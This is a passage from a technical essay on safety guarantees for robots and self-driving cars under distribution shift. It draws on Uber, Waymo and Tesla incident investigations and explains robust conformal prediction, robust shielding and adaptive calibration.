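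These failures show which conditions engineers can leave out of a model. They don't refute a proof, because no published theorem of the kind explained above covered any of these vehicles. They also reveal little about how often such failures happen, because investigators look into incidents and not uneventful trips. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless cars and appears in several of the investigations. It says its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces crashes with injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

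### Conditions missing from the model

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a dry, lit street, away from any crosswalk. The car combined data from radar, a laser scanner and a camera (KPBS, 2019).

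The sensors worked, and radar detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). A car at 40 mph travels about 100 metres in that time, and it can stop within about 23 metres if it brakes hard at 7 m/s².

The software failed at the next stage, which had to identify Herzberg and predict her path. Streetsblog SF (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict her path after each change. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Smart Cities Dive reported that the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the braking system was not designed to avoid a collision that close. The operator in the driver's seat braked after the car hit her. By the time the NTSB published its final report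 in 2019, Uber had made extensive changes to the software.

In terms of robust guarantees, the set of allowed disturbances did not include a person crossing mid-block, so even a flawless reachability calculation over that set would not have covered Herzberg. The warehouse equivalent is a model that assumes people enter the junction only from the aisles, when staff also come through a gap between two shelves.

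Waymo's cars had a milder version of this problem on freeways in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's own account of 13 entries into closed construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

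The 13 entries happened on only three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The zero-failure rule and most of the other calculations in the previous section treat runs as independent, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same roadworks. A hundred safe trips past one construction site are therefore much weaker evidence than one safe trip past each of a hundred sites.

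Waymo had installed new software on every affected car by 29 June, but its cars later entered construction zones again, and in November California barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and filed another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet.

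### Sensors that degrade

A sensor can also stop delivering the information the controller was built to use. In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from the inputs to its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), and relying on cameras alone. It added a monitor that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and alert the driver, who must supervise the car at all times.

In March 2026, NHTSA finished the first stage of an investigation into whether that monitor works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until just before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

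The assumption that the car would detect when its cameras had become unreliable was wrong. Detection is hard to ensure when the monitor depends on the same cameras, because an image of an empty road in fog can be nearly identical to one of a foggy road with a grey car on it.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla itself concluded from its analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the crash count is too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

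The investigation has since moved to an engineering analysis, which the agency must complete before it can seek a recall. It now covers 3.2 million cars, according to Chakraborty (2026), and Electrek reports that the agency is looking at six more incidents that may be related.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the handover to the driver.

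Those are the numbers that a safety calculation would need. Suppose the cameras can detect a stationary car in fog from a distance $D$, and that $t$ seconds pass before anyone brakes. The car can stop in time if

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le D.$$

With $D = 40$ metres, $b = 7$ m/s² and a delay of 2 seconds, the highest safe speed is about 30 mph. If a late alert increases the delay to 4 seconds, the highest safe speed drops to about 19 mph. (These values are illustrative, not Tesla's.) A car that doesn't detect fog will use the clear-air value of $D$.

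### People hidden from view

The incident most like the warehouse junction case happened near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a driverless Waymo car hit the child, who suffered minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

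Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) relays Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may well be true, but it compares reactions after the child became visible. The sensing condition concerns the seconds before that, when the child was part of the state but not the observation.

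A small difference in speed at that stage can decide the outcome. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that approached at 16 mph would have slowed to $\sqrt{16^2 - 253} \approx 1.7$ mph at the point where the other car made contact. This calculation is rough, since the child was moving too. It also relies on hindsight, because the car could not have known where a child would appear, or whether one would.

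Waymo's software could have used the context, since double-parked cars outside a school are more likely to hide a child at drop-off time than at midnight. The public accounts don't establish how much weight the software gave to such cues, and the NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published its summary of the crash.

A car can also lose sight of people it has already seen. One of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The officer's instruction still applied while the officer was out of sight, so a policy needs memory to handle this case reliably, however good its current camera image is. Waymo finished updating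 the software on 6 November.

### Detection without the right decision

Two other Waymo recalls fit none of these categories well, because the cars had detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

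Slowing down was the wrong fallback for this hazard because it doesn't help much in water that can carry a car off at any speed. Better cameras would not have corrected that. Slowing down is a sensible response to most uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to react and softens any impact.

Waymo's interim remedy for all 3,791 affected vehicles changed the maps and weather rules, but not the driving software, so that the cars would avoid fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This restricts the test distribution to exclude conditions the controller can't handle, which is a legitimate way to restore the distributional condition if the forecasts and maps are good enough to keep the cars out of those conditions. NHTSA (2026) accepted the recall but asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

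In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because some of its cars stopped for school buses but then drove on while children were still getting on or off. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two features. The software had long followed a rule to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After that, if a car was waiting for a bus, the software could wrongly predict that the bus driver wanted to leave and move the car to clear the road. No sensor measures the driver's intention directly.

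The old rule had caused no known problem of this kind before the update, so any safe mileage from before August was evidence about a different controller. Waymo found the earliest known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring and installed a correction on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations but had hit nobody.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

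An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a human error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Asking a person was the car's fallback when its perception was uncertain. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

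In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Judging the correction also requires the number of encounters with stopped buses before and after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the inquiry opened about a year after the correction. If the cars met the same number of buses every month, a correction that cut the incident rate by two thirds would still leave twice as many incidents after it as before. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

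### People who adapt to the robot

The last cause is that the robot itself changes the conditions it operates in. Mahrous and Di Pietro's theory covers this kind of loop in general, and the Tesla files suggest how it could arise on the road. When a car nearly always drives well, the driver supervising it has less and less reason to watch the road closely, so the car's good record can reduce the attention its safety depends on.

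In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA states that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised the system was impaired, or that it was up to them to intervene. It asks why Tesla changed the degraded-visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. It also quotes company posts about what drivers can do with their time, including one by Elon Musk about making espresso while the car drives.

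This evidence is indirect, because the letter documents what Tesla told its customers and what the regulator suspects but contains no measurements of drivers' attention before and after they got used to the software. Still, if a company tests such a system with alert, trained supervisors, its test drivers come from a different distribution than its customers.

### Controlled tests with robot arms

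In simulation, researchers can change one thing at a time and measure how large a change a policy tolerates. Accident files don't allow this, because many things change at once on a real road. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks for testing robot arms, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many of the policies tested on it are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The best of these models complete well over 90% of the standard tasks, which closely resemble the demonstrations they learned from.

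*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered seven features of these tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes to the viewpoint and starting position were among the most damaging. Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, and further tests indicated that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

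*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks dropped to 0% in the benchmark's most general setting. They kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers swapped the target for an unrelated object, and they behaved no differently when the instruction was gibberish. Much of the original score apparently came from memorised movements.

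These results also give a lower bound on the size of the shift. If success falls from 95% to 30%, the probability of failure rises by 0.65, so the total variation distance $d$ is at least 0.65. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the $\alpha + d$ limit would then be at least 70%. A person might call the change between the two scenes slight, so how large a shift looks to people is a poor guide to how large it is for the policy.

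Success rates don't measure safety, though. An arm that freezes when someone moves the camera fails every task without harming anyone, and an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the bowl can still score a success. When the success rate falls from 95% to 30%, dangerous movements could become more common, become less common or stay equally common. To measure that change, a test has to count collisions, dropped objects or excessive forces separately from completed tasks. The drone experiments by Feldman and colleagues came closer to doing this.

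Both benchmarks are also simulations. They isolate the effect of moving the camera better than tests in a real kitchen could, but the percentages should not be read as forecasts of a real arm's performance.

### Whether more data would solve the problem

A common reply is that these failures come from too little data, and that training on enough varied experience would cover nearly every situation. Tesla made a strong version of this claim in one of the posts in NHTSA's letter, where it put the fleet's total driving at half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

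That rate comes to about 206 million miles a day, so an event that occurs once in 100 million miles would happen roughly twice a day. This is a good argument that fleet data would help prevent failures like the one in Tempe. A fleet of that size would soon encounter people crossing in the middle of a block, and a policy trained on those encounters should handle them better than one whose designers never considered them.

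But the data help only if the company can find the relevant cases. That may be hard, since Tesla has had difficulty consistently identifying crashes that happened with the software engaged. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks for the number of training, validation and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust, as well as for mileage. The fleet figure also seems to count every mile driven in a Tesla, including those driven by a person, which may be useful for training but don't test the software.

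More data helps much less when the sensors don't capture the relevant information. Suppose that, in thick fog, the camera image is the same whether or not there is a stopped car ahead. A network can't learn to tell the two situations apart from such images, however many it trains on. It can learn how often there is a car, say once in 50 such images, which is useful if the policy slows down accordingly. Someone still has to decide how much to slow down for a 2% chance of a stopped car. The child behind the SUV presents the same problem. From a large data set, the car could learn that children are common near schools in the morning, but not whether one is standing behind that SUV. A second type of sensor may help more in fog than another billion miles of video, though it won't help detect the child if the SUV blocks that sensor too.

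The school bus case complicates the argument for a different reason. Waymo's cars had stopped for the buses before driving on, so a lack of experience with school buses is not an obvious explanation. The fault appeared when an update to one part of the software changed what another part did. Engineers can still catch such a fault by running the new software on encounters recorded before the update, but only as long as the other road users would have behaved the same way. Once the car drives on where it used to wait, the recording no longer shows what the bus driver or the children would have done next.

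## Guarantees that cover a set of possible distributions

If the distribution of conditions at the junction shifts by a total variation distance $d$, a conformal guarantee's limit on the failure probability rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + d$. A team that works this out after fixing the robot's margin can only weaken its claim or stop the robot. In *distributionally robust* control, the team decides in advance how large a shift the guarantee must cover, then computes a margin wide enough for every shift up to that size.

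The distributions that the guarantee must cover make up the *ambiguity set*. It usually contains every distribution $Q$ within a chosen distance $r$, the radius, of the calibration distribution $P$:

$$\mathcal{U}_r = \{Q : D(Q, P) \le r\}.$$

The robot must then meet the failure limit under the worst of them:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_r} \Pr_Q(\text{failure}) \le \alpha.$$

When $r = 0$, this is the ordinary guarantee. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into conformal prediction with a method that keeps its success rate almost exactly at the chosen level for any test distribution in such a set.

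The guarantee now requires the test distribution to lie within $r$ of the calibration distribution rather than equal it. This condition is easier to satisfy, but someone still has to justify the value of $r$.

### What each distance measures

The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, but not how far it has moved. If 1% of crossings change, the distance is at most 0.01, whether the forecasts for those crossings get worse by a centimetre or by three metres.

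An *f-divergence* takes the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one, applies a convex function $f$ and averages the result over the old distribution. The function $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation, and $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a previously impossible outcome can now happen. A Kullback–Leibler set can therefore cover changes in how often already possible outcomes happen, but not forecast errors of a size that could not occur before.

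The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. The ∞-Wasserstein distance replaces the average with the longest distance that any of the mass moves.

Under the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, a fraction $\rho$ of the scores may move by any amount, and the rest may move by up to $\varepsilon$.

The table applies these distances to the forecast errors at the junction.

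| Change | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | 1-Wasserstein | Lévy–Prokhorov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runners rise from 10% to 15% of crossings | at most 0.05 | at most 0.012 | depends on how much larger the errors are for runners | $\varepsilon = 0$, $\rho = 0.05$ is enough |
| Every error grows by 2 cm | anything up to 1 | can be infinite | 2 cm | $\varepsilon$ = 2 cm, $\rho = 0$ |
| 1% of crossings now involve a scooter, with errors 3 m beyond the old range | 0.01 | infinite | about 3 cm | $\varepsilon = 0$, $\rho = 0.01$ |

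The second row could describe a winter in which everyone wears heavy boots and walks slightly differently. Suppose the forecasts for people at a packing bench always missed by 10 to 11 cm before the change and miss by 12 to 13 cm after it. The old and new error distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, even though an extra 2 cm of margin would restore the guarantee. The 1-Wasserstein distance has the opposite weakness, because it gives similar values for the harmless boots and the dangerous scooters.

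### Calibrating for the worst case

When the radius is measured in total variation, the correction is to subtract it from the failure limit. Keeping $\alpha = 0.05$ under a radius of $r = 0.04$ therefore requires calibrating at $0.05 - 0.04 = 0.01$. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses this correction in software that watches a running system and predicts whether it will break a rule.

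The minimum number of calibration runs becomes

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\alpha - r} - 1,$$

which is 99 here, compared with 19 when there is no shift. The requirement grows quickly as $r$ approaches $\alpha$: a radius of 0.02 needs 33 runs, 0.045 needs 199 and 0.049 needs 999.

At $r = 0.05$ or more, no finite threshold works, because for any threshold the team chooses, the ambiguity set contains a distribution in which 5% of crossings have larger errors. A physical limit on the error would help in principle but not much in practice, because a person who runs at 3 m/s for ten seconds can end up 30 metres from where the network predicted they would stand.

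This severely restricts guarantees against rare failures. A failure limit of 0.1% requires a radius below 0.001, so the team must argue that the shift affects fewer than one crossing in a thousand. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 crossings under the new conditions with no unusual ones, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule. A team that had those 3,000 crossings could calibrate on them instead.

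Choosing another f-divergence doesn't solve the problem. Consider a Kullback–Leibler set with a radius of 0.012, which is just about large enough to include December's extra runners. A finite threshold exists for every $\alpha$, because the set excludes distributions with errors of a size that was impossible under the original distribution. For a failure limit of 0.1%, however, the formula of Cauchois and colleagues requires calibrating to a failure rate of roughly two in a billion, which would take over 400 million recorded crossings. The requirement is this strict because the threshold must also cover distributions in which the whole change falls on the worst crossings.

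The size of the shift also depends on whether the team measures it between whole trajectories or between the scores. The 2023 paper and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) both limit the shift between whole trajectories, which can be much larger.

### A margin for small changes and a reserve for rare ones

The Lévy–Prokhorov set corrects the threshold in two places. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* takes a higher score from the calibration data to allow for rare large changes, then adds a fixed margin for small ones:

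$$q_{\text{rob}} = \text{Quantile}_{\,1-\alpha+\rho+(2+\rho-\alpha)/M}(s_1,\dots,s_M) + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the team has recorded 199 crossings and wants $\alpha = 0.05$. It allows every error to change by up to 3 cm and 2% of crossings to change completely. Ordinary conformal prediction uses the 190th smallest score. The robust version uses the 195th and adds 3 cm. If those two scores are 0.40 and 0.52 metres, the distance the robot keeps from each forecast position grows from 0.90 to 1.05 metres.

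Handling the boots this way requires an extra 3 cm but no extra data. Handling the scooters is slightly more demanding than before. $\rho$ must still stay below $\alpha$, and the correction for a finite sample is looser, so with $\rho = 0.04$ the formula needs at least 199 runs instead of 99.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out a drawback of the original method that all these sets share. The worst case does not distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. At the junction, more people running would be the first kind of change, and people who look the same as before but turn more suddenly would be the second. The robot can count runners without waiting to see whether its forecasts were right, so it doesn't need to treat their number as completely unknown within the radius. The paper handles the two kinds of change separately,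 which makes its method more efficient.

### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, take this further by measuring the current conditions and producing calibration data to match. Applied to the junction, their method would work as follows:

1. The team chooses an observable parameter that reflects how people are behaving, such as traffic density.
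2. Before deployment, it records crossings at many densities and trains a diffusion model on the forecast errors. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, and this one takes the density as an input.
3. During operation, the robot measures the density and has the model generate several hundred errors typical of it.
4. The robot computes a conformal threshold from the generated errors and enlarges it by an allowance for a radius $r$. The radius now has to cover only the difference between generated and real errors at the same density.
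5. A model predictive controller plans the next several steps so that the robot keeps its distance from every position within the threshold of a forecast. It carries out the first step and plans again.

As before, each score is the largest error in a whole run, but here the errors are scaled and cover all forecast lengths and people. If the radius is correct and the controller finds a plan at every step, the probability of any violation during the run is at most the chosen level.

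Generating errors takes much less computation than generating complete trajectories, so the robot can generate as many as it needs. But the generated errors contain no new information about real people. If the model has never learned that someone occasionally sprints, a million samples from it will not include a sprint, so the radius must be large enough to account for the omission.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one of them coming towards the robot in the same lane. Across ten test environments, the obstacles' destinations shifted sideways in small, equal steps. The observable parameter was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The researchers trained the diffusion model on five of the environments and held out the other five. The target success rate was 90%.

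A robot that planned only once, at the start, collided often when the calibration data came from a single fixed distribution. Generated data without the allowance for $r$ also led to some violations. Two versions with the allowance, which computed $r$ differently, were almost perfectly safe and met the 90% target for their forecasts in all ten environments. When the robot replanned at every step, even the versions with poor thresholds had fewer collisions. Replanning can therefore hide poor calibration, so the runs without it test the thresholds better.

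Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer. With 500 to 1,000 generated samples, the total stayed under half a second, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. But the simulator's time step was an eighth of a second, so a planner that needed the full half second would fall four steps behind. A delivery robot driving at 1.5 m/s would travel 0.75 metres in that half second.

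The method depends on the parameter capturing whatever has changed. Suppose density stays the same in December, but the temporary staff don't know how the robot behaves. The model will generate errors for regular staff at that density, and the guarantee will hold only if $r$ happens to be large enough to cover the difference. In the paper's experiments, the generated errors were closest to the real ones when the parameter matched the test environment, and the distance grew as the mismatch increased. The sensing condition also applies to the parameter, because a robot that can't see the people behind the shelves will underestimate the density.

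For a value with no recorded data, Rahaman and colleagues estimate $r$ by pooling data from the nearest values they do have. This is a reasonable way to interpolate, but the theorem does not guarantee that the estimate is large enough. The simulation was a mild test, since four of the five new environments lay between training environments and the fifth was one step beyond them. The results therefore provide little evidence about a density twice as high as any on record.

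### Shields built from estimated transitions

The same idea applies to dynamics models. In a *robust* Markov decision process, each state and action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. The calculation becomes a game in which the robot picks an action and an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities in the set.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use such a model to build shields when the true transition probabilities are unknown. They first sample each action in each state many times in a simulator and compute a confidence interval for every transition probability. Suppose one action, tried 1,000 times in one state, never leads to a person stepping out. The simplest estimate of the probability that someone steps out is zero, and a shield based on it would treat this as impossible.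 For 95% confidence that 1,000 such intervals all contain the true probabilities, this interval runs from 0 to about 1.1%. If nobody steps out in 20,000 samples, the upper end falls to about 0.05%.

The next calculation finds the lowest failure probability $F(s)$ that the robot can ensure from each state:

$$F(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}\,[F(s')].$$

$F$ is 1 in every failure state, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities allowed by the intervals. The shield also tracks a budget, the failure probability the robot may still use during the run. It permits a choice of action only if the worst-case expected budget needed afterwards is no larger than the budget that remains.

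For example, suppose the remaining budget is 5%. Driving on leads either to a clear aisle, where $F$ is 1%, or to a person stepping out, where $F$ is 30%. If someone steps out with probability 10%, driving on needs a budget of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and the shield permits it. If the data only show that this probability is between 5% and 20%, the shield must use 20%. Driving on then needs 6.8%, so the robot may drive on only if it randomizes between that and a safer action.

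Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the failure limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove that, under some further conditions, a shielded robot can still earn almost as much reward as any policy that is safe for the whole set. An earlier shield for interval models was also safe but blocked more than necessary.

The shields were tested on six small problems, including a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built from simple point estimates tended to yield high rewards, but they often fell below the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields stayed above that level. When there was too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required level, so the robot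 could not be certified.

Several of the problems required only a 50% chance of staying safe, and the strictest required 99%. Each evaluation ran 15 episodes with each of three random seeds, for 45 in total. Even if all 45 were safe, that would only show a failure rate below about 6%, so support for the 99% shield has to come from the proof.

The intervals cover sampling error, not distribution shift. They reflect uncertainty about the simulator and shrink as it produces more samples. If the simulated people step out less often than real ones, more samples will only narrow the intervals around the wrong probability. Someone could widen the intervals to allow for the difference, but would have to choose by how much. The sampling also requires a simulator that can start from any state. The grid with bombs has 225 cells and five actions, so taking 1,000 samples for each pair of cell and action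 requires more than a million trials.

### Planning when the noise has an unknown shape

Many planners assume that disturbances such as wheel slip follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with only the disturbance's support, meaning the range of values it can take, and learns the rest of the distribution from data. The method requires many independent recorded runs and a robot whose dynamics are linear or can be made linear by a controller.

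The method records how far the robot strays from its planned path and draws a 1-Wasserstein ball around the sampled deviations. Other planners of this type treat the radius as a setting to tune, according to Gracia and colleagues, who compute it from the data. One part of their formula is

$$\phi\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\phi$ is the width of the support, $N$ the number of runs and $1-\delta$ the confidence. For a support one metre wide and 99.9% confidence, this part is 1.9 cm with 10,000 runs and 0.19 mm with 100 million. The other part also shrinks with more data, but more slowly when the deviations have many dimensions. For that reason the method tracks only the quantities that matter for collisions, such as position.

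To find the worst case, the planner moves the sampled positions closest to an obstacle into it until the average distance moved, taken over all the probability, reaches the radius. Suppose that the radius is 1 mm and every sampled position is 10 cm from a shelf. Moving 1% of the probability by 10 cm gives an average of 1 mm, so the worst-case collision probability is 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the robot would have to stay a metre away, and for 0.01% ten metres, unless the known limits of the noise rule out such large deviations. A Wasserstein set therefore permits guarantees against rare failures, but the required margin is inversely proportional to the allowed failure probability.

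Gracia and colleagues compared their planner with two that use only the noise's mean and covariance and account for every distribution with those values. The table gives the share of 100 attempts in which each planner found a path within five minutes.

| Environment | Noise | Two earlier planners | New planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random obstacles | Gaussian | 13% and 25% | 81% |
| Ten random obstacles | non-Gaussian | 3% and 9% | 76% |
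| Narrow gap (width 0.5) | non-Gaussian | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Narrower gap (width 0.3) | Gaussian | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Narrower gap (width 0.3) | non-Gaussian | 0% and 0% | 33% |

In open spaces, all three planners nearly always found a path, and the earlier ones were often faster. In simulation, the new planner's paths succeeded in 99% to 100% of trials. The limit on the probability of failure applied to each time step rather than to a whole run. It appears to have been 1%, although the paper prints 0.01 as the required *safety* probability.

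The planner used 100 million sampled runs. If each run had 39 steps of a tenth of a second, a real robot would need about 12 years to record them, so in practice the data would have to come from a simulator. The proof also assumes that the unknown noise distribution never changes. A freshly waxed floor would change it, and with so many samples, the ball of distributions that the guarantee covers is too small to allow for much change.

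### Who sets the radius, and what it costs

The main objection to these guarantees is that they replace one assumption about the test distribution with another, the radius. Rahaman and colleagues accept that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They reply that engineers can treat the radius as an adjustable safety margin, as they do elsewhere in robust control, or estimate it from a few runs under the new conditions. That estimate is sound only if the runs include the troublesome cases. The paper also gives a formula that bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a type of average, but its tests use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, a maximum. A bound on the first doesn't in general bound the second, so the formula supports the guarantee less strongly than one might expect from its exactness.

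Cauchois and colleagues estimate the likely future shift from variation within the existing data, and prove that their estimators converge to the right values as the data grow. They report good results on newly collected versions of standard image datasets. The warehouse team could do the same by measuring how much the forecast errors varied between shifts, weeks and corners, and choosing a radius that covers that variation. This seems the most defensible option because it bases the radius on observed variation. The radius would still be too small if the records ran from June to November and the temporary staff arrived in December.

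The formulas for the shield and the planner don't require this judgement, but only because they solve an easier problem. A team can use them to bound how far its sample may be from the distribution that produced it, but not how far that distribution may be from next month's.

The other objection is that a robot prepared for the worst case will be too cautious to be useful. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this a typical limitation of robust methods when data are scarce, and show that rewards recover as samples accumulate. Gracia and colleagues concede that their planner is more cautious than one given the true distribution. More data help in both cases by reducing sampling error, but they don't reduce an allowance for future shifts. For that, it is better to measure part of the shift, as Rahaman and colleagues do, so that the remaining radius can be small.

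A few centimetres can decide whether a robot can get through a narrow aisle. If the aisle is two metres wide and the robot must keep 1.05 metres from each forecast position, it can't pass anyone walking down the middle. The guarantee for the predictive controller assumes that a plan exists at every step, so it no longer applies if the radius is large enough to rule out every plan. The robot then has no route and must rely on its fallback. Stopping is a good fallback at the junction, where the half-metre rule applies only to a moving robot, but a car on a freeway has no equally safe option.

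## Conditions that change during operation

A team that relies on an ambiguity set has to choose the set's radius before the robot starts work. Once the robot is in use, every crossing shows how far people stray from the forecasts. The robot can use these errors to adjust its margin, and the team can use them to decide how much of a new policy to allow or when to take the robot out of service.

### Moving the threshold after each error

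Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the failure level $\alpha$ fixed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the level change at every step, depending on whether the latest forecast error exceeded its threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss (an error above the threshold) and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A lower level means a higher threshold. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 successes to undo one miss. If the level drops below zero, which takes six misses in a row starting from 0.05, the threshold becomes infinite and the junction robot has to stop.

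The proof is short. While the level is below zero, the infinite threshold rules out a miss, so the level rises again. While it is above 1, every step counts as a miss, so it falls. One update changes the level by less than $\gamma$, so it always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma},$$

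and because both levels on the right lie in that range,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a starting value of 0.05, the average miss rate can differ from its target by at most 0.96/10 = 0.096 after 1,000 steps and 0.0096 after 10,000.

Nearly all of the 0.096 error is an allowance for too few misses. For too many misses, the numerator is at most $\alpha_1 + \gamma = 0.06$, so with a target of 0.05, the miss rate after 1,000 steps can't exceed 5.6%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this one-sided version. The proof assumes nothing about how people move, so the bound holds even if they are trying to defeat the forecasts.

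A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the robot erratic. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the excess after 1,000 steps is at most 0.0015, but a single miss is enough to make the threshold infinite. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they highlighted four on which a fixed level had clearly failed. The adaptive level kept coverage close to the 90% target on these four, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

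### A long-run average and a single collision

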